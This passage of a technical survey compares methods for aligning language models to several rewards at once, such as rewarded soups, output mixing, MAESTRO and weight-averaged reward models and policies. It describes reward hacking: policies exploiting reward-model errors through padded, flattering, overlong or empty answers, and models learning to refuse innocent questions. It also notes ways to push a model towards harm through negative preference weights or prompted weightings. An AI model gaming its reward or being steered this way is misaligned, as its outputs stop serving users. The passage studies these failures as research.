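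The 12.8% figure is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero. A rise from 1.00 to 1.128 is a gain of 12.8%, but if the reward model added 1 to every score, the same improvement would be a gain of 6.4%. The soup baseline also used the preference weights as merging coefficients, without a search for better ones.

Xie and colleagues, who also used LLaMA-2 7B, found almost no difference between output mixing and soups. They measured hypervolume, where higher is better. Output mixing scored 1.08 and soups 1.06 on helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores were 1.09 and 1.12 on helpfulness and humour, and 0.62 and 0.61 on two rewards for Reddit summaries. Xie and colleagues were promoting a third method, Bone Soup, so they had less reason than Shi and colleagues to favour either of these two.

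Part of the disagreement may come from the coefficients. A hypervolume covers soups with a range of coefficients, so it doesn't matter which soup goes to which user, whereas the 12.8% figure depends on one particular soup. The coefficients can't be the full explanation, because Shi and colleagues' fronts differed too. Their experts may also have moved further apart during training. Soups approximate output mixing well only when the experts are close together, as they may have been in Xie and colleagues' tests.

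The methods differ clearly when a preference weight is negative. In a test with Alpaca-7B, Shi and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 5 and harmlessness a weight of −4. Output mixing still produced fluent text, which scored −14.9 on harmlessness, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness expert alone. The soup only repeated the word "Start". Its weights lay beyond the helpfulness expert by four times the distance between the two experts, too far for the approximation to hold. Output mixing also raises a security concern here, because anyone who has both experts can use the harmlessness expert to make the other more harmful without any training.

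### How preference weights enter a single model

The simplest way to tell one model what a user wants is to write it in the prompt. MAESTRO, the method in Lee, Cho and Park's *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), starts each prompt with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each goal. The percentages vary during training, and PPO maximises the rewards weighted in the same proportions, so the model learns to follow the sentence.

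*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also puts the weights in the prompt, but its method, MO-ODPO, learns from comparisons. The model writes two responses, reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update. For example, if response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, while B scores 0.5 and 0.8, then A wins by 0.76 to 0.56 when helpfulness has 80% of the weight, and B wins by 0.74 to 0.34 when it has 20%. The model therefore learns to prefer different responses under different weights. If one response is better on both rewards, it wins whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing from that pair about how to use them.

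Rewards-in-Context, which Yang, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts target scores in the prompt instead of preference weights. The developer scores existing responses with each reward model, adds the scores to the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to imitate the responses. In later rounds the model writes new responses, and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. The method avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer has to know the range of each reward and translate a user's preference weights into target scores.

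Wang, Kidambi and colleagues' Conditional Language Policy, also from 2024, is the closest of these methods to a rewarded soup. It keeps separate parameters for each reward and averages them according to the preference weights, but does this during training as well as afterwards. Each training step draws random preference weights, averages the parameters accordingly, and adjusts them to improve the averaged model. The method therefore optimises the models between the experts directly, whereas an ordinary soup trains only the experts. The rewards can share some parameters to save memory, and Gupta and colleagues note that adding the preference weights to the prompt can make the model follow them more closely.

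Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, insert the weights at the other end of the network. A small network $g$ turns the preference weights $\mu$ into a vector, and the model adds this to its final internal state $h$ just before the output layer $W$ (ignoring a constant):

$$W\big(h+g(\mu)\big) = Wh + Wg(\mu).$$

The second term depends on the user's weights but not on the prompt or the response so far, so for a given user it always raises or lowers a given token's score by the same amount. It could make "sorry" more likely after every prompt, but not only after dangerous ones. The change would matter most where the model was already undecided.

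During training, a second network predicts preference weights for each prompt. The policy answers using those preference weights and learns to imitate the top-scoring 70% of its answers. The second network is then updated to fit both the reward scores and the answers that the policy is likely to produce. In an ablation, preference weights calculated directly from the reward scores worked worse than random ones.

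### Which preferences to train on

A model trained on varying preference weights can do well on some combinations of weights and poorly on others, so the developer has to decide how often each combination appears in training. Gupta and colleagues found that the right choice depends on the task. When they drew mostly extreme weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless but nothing in between. When they drew mostly balanced weights for summarization, the model responded in much the same way whatever the weights were. They tuned the sampling separately for each task.

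Maximising the average reward can also leave a minority of users worse off. Suppose 10% of the sampled preferences are hard to serve. A change that raises the reward by 0.1 for the other 90% and lowers it by 0.1 for this 10% improves the average by 0.08, so training will favour it.

Lee and colleagues address this by letting an adversary choose the preferences. With $J_\mu(\theta)$ as the policy's average reward when a user has preference weights $\mu$, MAESTRO aims for

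$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_\mu(\theta)\big].$$

$\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that sum to one, and $\alpha$ controls which weights come up most often. Before each policy update, the adversary moves $\alpha$ towards the preferences that the current policy performs worst on, and the policy then trains on weights from the new distribution. The adversary uses a smoothed ranking of the responses in each batch instead of their raw scores, so a reward with large values doesn't dominate.

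Lee and colleagues compared this with three fixed distributions. Mostly balanced weights were the best fixed choice for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. The adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs. One weakness of the approach is that a low score doesn't prove more training would help, because the best possible score is lower for some preferences than for others.

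### How the adjustable models compare with soups

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They trained every method on LLaMA-2 7B, and averaged the hypervolumes over five random seeds. Higher is better:

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
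| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO did much better than plain soups on all three pairs and was level with Bone Soups on summaries. Panacea is also a single adjustable model, which feeds the preference weights into its adapters as scaling factors and trains on a fixed distribution of preferences. It did worse than plain soups on every pair, so training one model on many preferences does not by itself guarantee a better front.

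The comparison with soups was reasonably fair. The soups' experts used the same PPO settings as MAESTRO, and together they took 18.5 GPU-hours to train on harmlessness and helpfulness, against 9.0 for MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues did not tune the settings for plain soups, but they repeated the test against Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO did better each time. They ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step.

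They also report the weighted reward for whichever preference each method served worst. On harmlessness and helpfulness, this was 0.76 for MAESTRO and 0.29 for the soups. The soups were at a disadvantage here because their merging coefficients were copied from the preference weights, and a search might have found better ones. On summaries, the two methods were about equal, at −0.28 and −0.27.

MAESTRO still led when Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with reward models not used in training. The check also exposed a flaw in the original harmlessness reward model for one dataset, which gave high scores for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Every method had learned to exploit this.

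Xie and colleagues also found that Rewards-in-Context did better than soups on summaries but worse as an assistant. It scored 0.45 on helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.66 on helpfulness and humour, both well below the soups. On summaries it scored 1.23, twice the soups' score. This may be because the summary rewards conflict less. Lee and colleagues' two summary reward models ranked two responses in the same order 44% of the time, close to chance, while their harmlessness and helpfulness models did so only 26% of the time. When responses that score well on both rewards are easy to find, imitating the best examples may be enough.

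But a high hypervolume doesn't mean users can control the model. When Xie and colleagues tried 11 preference weightings on summaries, only six of the Rewards-in-Context results were on that method's front, while all 11 soups were on theirs. Xu and colleagues found that asking Rewards-in-Context for more of a quality sometimes produced less of it. Under Lee and colleagues' new reward models, its front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

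Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on PaLM 2 models of two sizes. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for an assistant, and factual consistency and overall quality for Reddit summaries. They trained MO-ODPO for two passes over the data and each of the soup's two experts for one, so the total training was similar. MO-ODPO had a better plotted front than ordinary rewarded soups in all four tests. Its responses also did better when judged by a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

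Much of this advantage seems to come from online DPO rather than from putting the weights in the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues also trained the soup's experts with online DPO, the soups reached the highest score on each individual reward and had a very wide front. MO-ODPO no longer dominated these soups, which are the fairer baseline. Gupta and colleagues still judge MO-ODPO's trade-offs to be better, because each expert did poorly on the other reward.

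How well MO-ODPO works may also depend on the model and the amount of training. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it with low-rank adapters on LLaMA-2 7B and tried several learning rates, sampling distributions and penalty strengths. The model gave similar responses for all preference weights, even after extra passes over the data. They attribute this to their setup, since Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a larger model for longer.

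The evidence for Meta-Aligner is weaker. Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B for Reddit summaries and Qwen3-4B for an assistant, and compared fronts by eye on 2,000 test prompts, without hypervolumes. The method matched soups on one pair of summary rewards, and they report that it scored higher in most of the other tests. However, they give no training settings for the soups' experts, so it is unclear whether they tuned the baseline carefully.

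For summaries, Xu and colleagues froze the whole language model and trained only the small network $g$ to carry the preference weights. If fixed changes to token scores can match an average of fully trained experts, either these rewards are easy to raise by changing word choice or the experts were poor.

None of these comparisons include Conditional Language Policy. In principle, it should improve on an ordinary soup wherever the soup's weak point is the averaged models between the experts, but a direct test would need to give both methods the same training budget.

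### Mixing denoising steps in image generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the network gives the mean $m_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over slightly cleaner images. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine these distributions with the same product rule that Shi and colleagues use for tokens. A product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, so the answer is exact:

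$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad m = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,m_i .$$

If the experts have equal variances, this is the weighted average of their means. Otherwise, the expert with the lower variance has more influence. Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for a step-by-step version of the training objective, in which the value of each step is calculated as if the pre-trained model will finish the image.

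One test used two Stable Diffusion v1.5 experts, one trained to match the prompt and the other to make attractive images. With equal weights, output mixing scored 0.61 for matching the prompt and 0.26 for attractiveness, while the soup scored 0.38 and 0.04. Output mixing took 10.1 seconds per image instead of 5.1, because both experts had to run. The prompts were all about colour, such as requests for a blue apple, so the gap could differ for other images.

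*Sample Reward Soups* (2026) describes a method that needs no trained experts. At each denoising step, it generates 30 slightly different versions of the image, scores them with one reward model, and estimates which direction of change would raise the score. It does this for each reward, then averages the directions according to the user's preference weights. Images for different users start from the same noise and stay similar in the early steps, so they can share one set of scores. In the later steps, where the images diverge, the method scores each user's image separately. Its fronts were better than those of soups made from three kinds of fine-tuned expert, and it needed 1.8 to 2.7 times fewer reward scores than calculating everything separately for each user. However, the reward models have to run every time someone requests an image, whereas a soup needs them only for training and for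 choosing coefficients.

### Which method to choose

For $N$ rewards, the methods for language models have the following requirements:

| Method | Training runs | In memory when answering | Can the developer add a value without retraining the rest? | Must the experts share an architecture and starting point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | $N$ | One merged model per trade-off in use | Yes, by training one expert | Yes, both |
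| Output mixing | $N$ | $N$ experts, or one base model and $N$ adapters | Yes, by training one expert | No, only a tokenizer |
| Mixed-reward training | One per trade-off | One model per trade-off in use | No | No experts |
| Conditional Language Policy | One joint run | Parameters for every reward, or one average per trade-off | No | Yes, by design |
| Rewards-in-Context, MO-ODPO, Meta-Aligner | One, sometimes in several stages | One model | No | No experts |
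| MAESTRO | One | One model | Partly, by changing the prompt | No experts |

The entry for MAESTRO is based on a test in which Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it for humour and helpfulness instead. Its responses covered most of a front and varied four to five times as much as the original model's responses to the same prompts. Only humour was new, and any language model's training data already includes some humour, so a more unusual value would probably need training of its own.

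If a developer knows all the values in advance and has a reward model for each, a single adjustable model is now the best choice. MAESTRO gave better Pareto fronts than plain soups with about half the training compute, and MO-ODPO did so with about the same amount. An adjustable model is also easier to serve, because each request includes its own preference weights and the server never has to merge models. However, these results come from experiments with two or three rewards at a time, and a prompt that lists 29 percentages might not work as well.

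A soup is more suitable when values are added one at a time or when different teams train the experts. It also gives the developer firmer control over the trade-off, because users cannot change a soup's merging coefficients by typing. If a sentence in the prompt sets the preference weights instead, a user might be able to write a similar one asking for 0% harmlessness.

Of the methods here, only output mixing works for experts of different sizes or from different model families, provided that they share a tokenizer. A developer can also use it to check a soup by running both on a few hundred prompts with the same experts. If they score about the same, as in Xie and colleagues' tests, the soup gives the same quality and takes a fraction of the compute to run. If output mixing is clearly better, the experts' weights have probably moved too far apart to average well, and the developer could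 train the experts again for fewer steps or with a stronger KL penalty.

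## Averaging as protection against errors in the reward

A rewarded soup lets a user choose a balance between rewards, but each reward is only an estimate of what people want. A policy trained on a reward can learn its mistakes. Averaging might also reduce the effect of these mistakes, because separately trained networks make partly different ones. A developer can average several reward models before training a policy, or train several policies on the same reward and average those. Alexandre Ramé, who led the work on *Rewarded Soups*, and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method of each kind in 2024.

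### How a policy exploits reward errors

Reward over-optimisation is easy to miss because the reward score keeps improving even after the policy starts producing responses that the reward model overrates, such as padded or flattering ones. The developer therefore cannot use the score to decide when to stop training.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to two weaknesses of reward models. First, people judged the training comparisons before the policy started to change, so as the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in those comparisons. It may give such text extreme scores, which pull the policy further in the same direction. Second, the labels are inconsistent. Labellers get tired, misread instructions, or fall back on simple signs of quality such as length, bullet points and politeness, and the reward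 model learns these habits too. A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably, but it also prevents real improvements.

Whether averaging helps depends on which errors the reward models have in common. Write the score from reward model $i$ as

$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_i(x,y),$$

where $r^*$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the reward models share, and $e_i$ is an error specific to model $i$. If the specific errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, averaging the scores of $M$ models cuts that variance to $\sigma^2/M$. The shared error stays exactly as it was.

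For example, suppose a developer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality and total error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to each other. The table shows how far above average the chosen response's true quality is expected to be:

| Reward models averaged | All of the error is specific to each model | Half of the error variance is shared | All of the error is shared |
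|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| No limit | 2.51 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

A perfect reward model would also reach 2.51. Six models with independent errors get most of the way to that value, but if all the models make the same mistakes, using more of them doesn't help.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found both kinds of error in real reward models. Optimising a policy against one reward model did not raise the policy's score under another trained on the same data, which suggests errors specific to one model. Combining the scores of several reward models reduced over-optimisation, and worked better when the models came from different pre-training runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of exploitation remained in both cases because all the models made similar errors.

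*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result that matches these findings. If the reward models are unbiased, a policy trained on their average score approaches the best policy for the true reward as the number of models grows. If they share a bias, the policy instead approaches the best policy for the biased average.

These results are for averaging scores. Averaging weights requires models that start from the same pre-trained model, so it cannot benefit from the variety between pre-training runs that Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful.

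### WARM averages the reward models

Combining the scores of six reward models means running all six on every response that the policy writes during training. WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, replaces them with one network:

1. Start each reward model from the same supervised fine-tuned language model, and add a final layer that outputs a score. Train this layer alone first, so that every run begins with a sensible version of it.
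2. Fine-tune $M$ copies on the same comparisons, with the data in different orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training).
3. Average the weights of the $M$ copies equally, and use the result as the reward model for training the policy.

The copies have to be similar enough to average but varied enough that their errors differ. When Ramé and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a single run, the gain was smaller, because the checkpoints were too alike. Starting the copies from different points along one supervised fine-tuning run added some variety without breaking linear mode connectivity.

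When separate reward models give a response different scores, the developer can see that the reward is unreliable and penalise the response. WARM loses this advantage because its averaged network gives only one score, which doesn't show how much the original models' scores differed.

### Why averaging might remove memorised errors

The first-order expansion that explains rewarded soups also implies that averaging the weights of similar reward models is nearly the same as averaging their scores. Weight averaging should therefore reduce errors specific to one run by a similar amount. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging, unlike score averaging, also suppresses whatever only a few of the runs have learned.

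The argument uses a simplified network with two stages. The first detects features of a response, and the second sets the weight of each feature. Each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. If a run learns the feature, its value for that feature is 1 in both stages; otherwise it is 0 in both.

Consider what happens with a very large number of runs. If we average the scores, a share $p_j$ of the runs contribute $1\times1$ and the rest contribute nothing, so the feature has strength $p_j$. If we average the weights, each stage has an average value of $p_j$, and the feature's strength is their product:

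$$\text{averaged scores: } p_j, \qquad\qquad \text{averaged weights: } p_j^2 .$$

Suppose 90% of runs learn to check whether a summary includes the main point, and 10% learn a quirk that helps them reproduce some wrong labels. Averaging the scores makes the useful feature 9 times as strong as the quirk, while averaging the weights makes it 81 times as strong. In a network with $L$ stages, a feature that a fraction $p_j$ of runs learn would have strength $p_j^L$, so rare features would be weakened even more.

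With only $M$ runs, the expected strength after averaging the weights is $p_j^2 + p_j(1-p_j)/M$. The ratio in the example is about 16 with two runs and 33 with six, so most of the benefit requires more than two models.

This very simple model assumes that features do not overlap, that each run learns a feature completely or not at all, and that training data are unlimited. Even if the model is roughly right, averaging filters features by how many runs learn them, not by how well they indicate quality. It would weaken a subtle but real sign of quality that few runs learn, along with the quirks, and leave a bad habit that every run learns ($p_j=1$) at full strength.

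### Tests with wrong labels and unfamiliar summaries

Ramé and colleagues tested the argument on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people. The reward models were much smaller versions of PaLM. To test them on unfamiliar data, the researchers used 92,000 comparisons between summaries from a different set of models, some not fine-tuned at all and some already trained with reinforcement learning.

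Averaging two reward models improved accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries, and averaging their weights worked about as well as averaging their scores. The gain was less than one percentage point, with all results between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%.

To test the effect of label noise, Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels and compared the two kinds of average on four sets of data:

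| Comparisons | Averaged weights against averaged scores |
|---|---|
| Training examples with swapped labels | Agreed with the wrong labels much less often |
| Training examples with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| New examples of the same kind | Similar or slightly more accurate |
| New examples from other models | More accurate |

Consistent with the argument, averaging the weights made the reward model worse at reproducing its training labels, especially the wrong ones, and better at judging new summaries. But the improvement was small. Swapping the labels lowered accuracy on new summaries by about five points, to around 71%, and averaging two models recovered less than one of those points.

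Random swaps are also easy to remove by averaging. No general rule explains them, so each run has to memorise them one by one, and different runs do this in different ways. But if labellers regularly prefer the longer summary, a simple rule explains many of their mistakes, and every run is likely to learn it, so averaging is less likely to remove it.

### Policies trained on an averaged reward

Small gains in a reward model's accuracy can matter more when a policy is optimized against it, because optimization can exploit the model's mistakes. Ramé and colleagues first tested this without any further training, by generating many summaries and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. With up to 1,000 summaries per post, the summary picked by a six-model WARM beat a random one up to 92.5% of the time. WARM also did better than the two best individual reward models, and a two-model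 WARM did better than averaging the scores of two models. They tested averaged scores only with two models, so the larger lead of the six-model WARM partly reflects the number of models.

They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning, and measured quality with a larger reward model that was not used in training. With a single reward model, the larger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. Averaging more reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Ten models delayed it longer than six but did not raise the peak further, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate individually. WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did, so the policy could safely move further from its starting point.

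The best policy trained with a six-model WARM won 79.4% of the time against a policy trained with a strong baseline, the individual reward model that Ramé and colleagues had picked as the most accurate on unfamiliar summaries. This effect is much larger than one would expect from the accuracy tests.

However, the judge was PaLM-L, which had also supplied the labels for training the reward models. If PaLM-L favors long summaries, the reward models will learn to favor them too, the policy will produce them, and the judge will rate them as better. The 79.4% result therefore shows that WARM reduced the reward models' errors in imitating PaLM-L, but not whether it reduced PaLM-L's errors in imitating people.

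### WARP averages the policies

*WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages the policies and leaves the reward model unchanged. All the policies train on the same reward, just as the networks in a model soup share one objective. The aim is to get as much reward as possible for a given KL divergence from the supervised model. The method averages weights at three stages.

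**A moving anchor.** The KL penalty normally ties the policy to the fixed reference policy. WARP ties it to a running average of the policy's own weights, which moves a little at every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \mu\,\theta, \qquad \mu = 0.01.$$

About half of the anchor comes from the last 70 steps. The penalty therefore prevents sudden changes but allows the policy to move a long way gradually.

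**Spherical interpolation.** The developer trains several policies in this way, each seeing the prompts in a different order. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that two runs made to the initial weights, and $\Omega$ the angle between those changes. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2 .$$

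WARP applies the formula to each layer separately, because the angle varies between layers. If the two changes are equally long, the merged change has that same length for every $\lambda$. A plain average is shorter. Its length is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{1-2(1-\cos\Omega)(\lambda-\lambda^2)},$$

which for an equal mix at a right angle is 71% of the original.

**Interpolation back towards the start.** The last stage mixes the merged model with the initial one:

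$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}} .$$

Lowering $\eta$ reduces the KL divergence, but it also reduces the reward. The developer can stop after this step or use the model at $\eta=0.3$ as the starting point for another round of all three stages.

In the experiments, the angle between the changes from two reinforcement learning runs was close to 90 degrees. At that angle, spherical interpolation with $\lambda=0.5$ multiplies each change by about 0.71, while a plain average multiplies it by 0.5. Both merged models therefore lie in the same direction from the starting model, but the spherical one is about 41% further away. This larger step resembles the extrapolation step in Bone Soup. When Ramé and colleagues extrapolated plain averages in a similar way, the results matched spherical interpolation at low KL divergence but fell behind it at high reward.

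The spherical formula has no such effect when applied to the full weights instead of the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. Those changes are so small that the weight vectors of two fine-tuned models point in almost the same direction, and the formula gives nearly a plain average.

### How much each stage of WARP contributes

Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, as a conversational assistant. With a fixed anchor, a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$ limited the reward to about −0.62, and $\beta=0.01$ limited it to about −0.46. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached the experiment's limit of 200 within about 1,000 steps. With the moving anchor, the policy reached higher rewards than with the fixed anchor at either penalty strength, and its rewards were at least as high at low KL divergence.

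Merging two of these policies by spherical interpolation produced a higher reward than either policy, with a slightly higher KL divergence. Plain averaging mostly lowered the KL divergence and added less reward. Moving the merged model back towards the initial model then reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward, so the resulting front lay above every point the original runs reached during training. Merging up to five policies improved the front further. Moving a single policy back towards the initial model gave a much smaller benefit, and averaging several checkpoints from its run did not help. As with WARM, the gain depended on independent runs.

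The next table compares the assistants with models from another company, Mistral. Each response scored 1.5 for "much better", 1 for "better", 0.5 for "slightly better", the corresponding negative numbers for worse, and 0 for a tie:

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Gemma 7B, version 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Released Gemma 7B, version 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
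| One run with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A single run with a moving anchor did about as well as Google's own release, and merging added 0.05 to 0.07. Two more rounds added up to another 0.05, and then progress stopped. Training two policies in each of three rounds takes 46,000 steps in total, about five times as many as the single run. It isn't clear what one policy would have achieved with the same compute, although training for longer is risky when the reward has flaws.

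The three-round model also scored higher than Gemma 7B version 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks reported, including school mathematics, where it scored 66.8 compared with 55.6. This is weak evidence about the effect of averaging, because the two models were trained differently and there are no benchmark scores for the single run.

WARP provides weaker evidence than WARM that averaging protects against errors in the reward. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model they had, so they had no better one to check its scores. They acknowledge that the reward model is accurate only while the policy stays near the supervised model. A higher reward at the same KL divergence could therefore come from better responses or from more efficient exploitation of the reward model's errors. The comparisons with Mistral favour better responses as the explanation, but they don't measure how many errors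 averaging removed.

### A test on a Polish model

Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, tested plain and spherical merging on PLLuM, a Polish model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it on more than 20,000 human comparisons using three methods: DPO; KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad without pairing them; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary imitation and needs no reference policy. They merged models in pairs, with three repetitions of each pairing.

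A language model compared the answers to 181 prompts with answers written by people, and counted how often the model's answer was at least as good. The table shows the difference between an equal merge and the mean of its two source models, in percentage points, averaged over seven criteria:

| Models merged | Plain average | Spherical interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and DPO | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| KTO and KTO | −0.6 | +0.7 |
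| ORPO and ORPO | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| ORPO and KTO | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| ORPO and DPO | −5.7 | +1.4 |
| DPO and KTO | −4.8 | −0.8 |

The first three rows are the closest to WARP because both runs in each row have the same objective. Merging made almost no difference in these rows, and one point is about two prompts, so the results could easily be chance. The contrast with WARP is likely because these methods learn from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, each policy trains on its own responses, so two runs drift apart and averaging has more independent error to cancel. Ramé and colleagues make a similar point, noting that their policies' weight changes were nearly perpendicular, whereas earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40 to 80 degrees.

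Motyka and colleagues conclude that models trained by different methods merge well. That holds for safety scores, which hardly changed in any merge. But the plain average's proactivity score fell 20 points below the mean of its source models for ORPO and DPO, and 22 points below it for DPO and KTO. These results clearly violate the property that Hypothesis 1 requires. Spherical interpolation removed the loss for ORPO and DPO and halved it for DPO and KTO, so part of the problem may be that a plain average shrinks what each model has learned.

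When Motyka and colleagues applied spherical interpolation to every layer, the merged models did not work at all. The models worked once they used plain averaging for the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Those layers had barely changed in training. Motyka and colleagues suggest that errors there do more damage because nothing rescales them afterwards. The formula may also be at fault, because it divides by the sine of the angle between two changes, and changes of zero length have no angle between them.

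### Averaging the reference policy

A developer can average the model that the KL penalty ties the policy to, instead of the policy itself. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two supervised models on the same data with different random seeds. The policy started from one of them, as usual, but the penalty measured the policy's distance from the average of the two.

Even before reinforcement learning, the average scored higher on a reward model than either supervised model. After training with PPO, the policies that used the averaged reference beat ordinary ones in all nine combinations of three models and three test sets. Most comparisons were ties. With a tie counted as half a win, the win rates ranged from 50.7% to 57.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, the wins and losses were 102 to 62 for Llama-2-7B, 109 to 65 for Mistral-7B and 154 to 117 for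 Gemma-2B. These differences are too large to be explained by chance.

However, the ordinary policies were a weak baseline, because PPO had barely improved them. On the same questions, they beat the supervised models they had started from only 50.4% to 50.6% of the time.

The two methods also used different penalty strengths, because Chegini and colleagues chose the best one for each, which was $\beta=0.2$ for the ordinary reference and $\beta=0.01$ for the averaged one. With the ordinary reference, $\beta=0.01$ produced gibberish. The averaged reference therefore allowed a much weaker penalty, which is some evidence that it protects against over-optimisation. With stronger penalties, however, the policy trained with the averaged reference learned to give very short or empty answers, and an empty answer has no KL divergence from any reference.

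Averaging the weights seems to matter, because the policy did slightly worse than ordinary PPO when the researchers kept both supervised models and averaged the two penalties instead. They did not add errors to the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the advantage would change as the reward became less accurate.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, did vary the noise. They studied iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses after each round, a reward model ranks them, and the next round trains on the new pairs. Normally each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so mistakes carry over from one round to the next. TPMM-DPO instead uses a weighted average of the policies from all rounds so far as the reference. It learns the weights from the preference data, with a bonus for spreading them out, because otherwise nearly all the weight goes to one policy.

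They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on helpfulness data and reversed a share of the labels at random. The table shows how often the final policy beat the supervised model, according to GPT-4.1-nano:

| Labels reversed | Last policy as reference | Averaged reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9% | 70.8% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 59.7% | 68.4% | 8.7 |
| 30% | 53.2% | 58.9% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 49.0% | 50.1% | 1.1 |
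| 70% | 42.8% | 46.4% | 3.6 |

The averaged reference helped most with 10% noise, but it helped nearly as much with none, so most of the gain seems to come from steadier training rather than from reducing the effect of wrong labels. With half the labels reversed, the data contain no information about which response is better, so averaging has nothing to recover. With 70% reversed, averaging slows the damage from the mostly wrong labels because the older policies limit how far the new one moves, but the result is still worse than no preference training.

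Learning the weights worked better than simply averaging the past policies. With 10% noise, the simple average reached 63.7%, about halfway between the ordinary method and the learned average. Another method, rDPO, which changes the loss to allow for a known rate of wrong labels, reached 65.9% without averaging.

These results are compatible with those of WARM and WARP, where averaging checkpoints from one run achieved little. Fu and Xue use the average only as an anchor, much like WARP's moving anchor, and their final policy is not an average.

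### Errors that every model shares

WARP also provides an example of an error that averaging does not correct. Reward models often prefer longer answers, and Ramé and colleagues found that their policies wrote more as the KL divergence grew. At the same KL divergence, policies from the third round of merging wrote longer answers than those from the first. Every policy had trained on the same reward model, so they had all learned to write long answers, and merging preserved this tendency.

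Changing the reward did help. Ramé and colleagues trained one policy with a small penalty on length, and its answers became much shorter. Merging this policy with one trained without the penalty reduced the length bias and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The two policies had different objectives, so this merge was closer to a rewarded soup than to the rest of WARP.

WARM has the same limitation. Ramé and colleagues expect that if all the reward models rely on length, the averaged one will too. Hiring more labellers would not solve this if the new ones took the same shortcuts. A developer has to look for shared errors directly, for instance by checking whether answers get longer during training or by asking people to rate responses that score unusually well. Reward models with different pre-training or different labellers would share fewer errors. Their weights might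 not average well, but the developer could still average their scores.

How well averaging protects a rewarded soup depends on what its experts have in common. If two experts' rewards are imperfect measures of the same quality, as in three of the original language tasks, averaging the experts equally should weaken any bad behaviour that only one of them has learned. The protection fades as the user shifts the merging coefficients towards one expert, and a soup that gives one expert a coefficient of 0.9 keeps most of that expert's bad behaviour.

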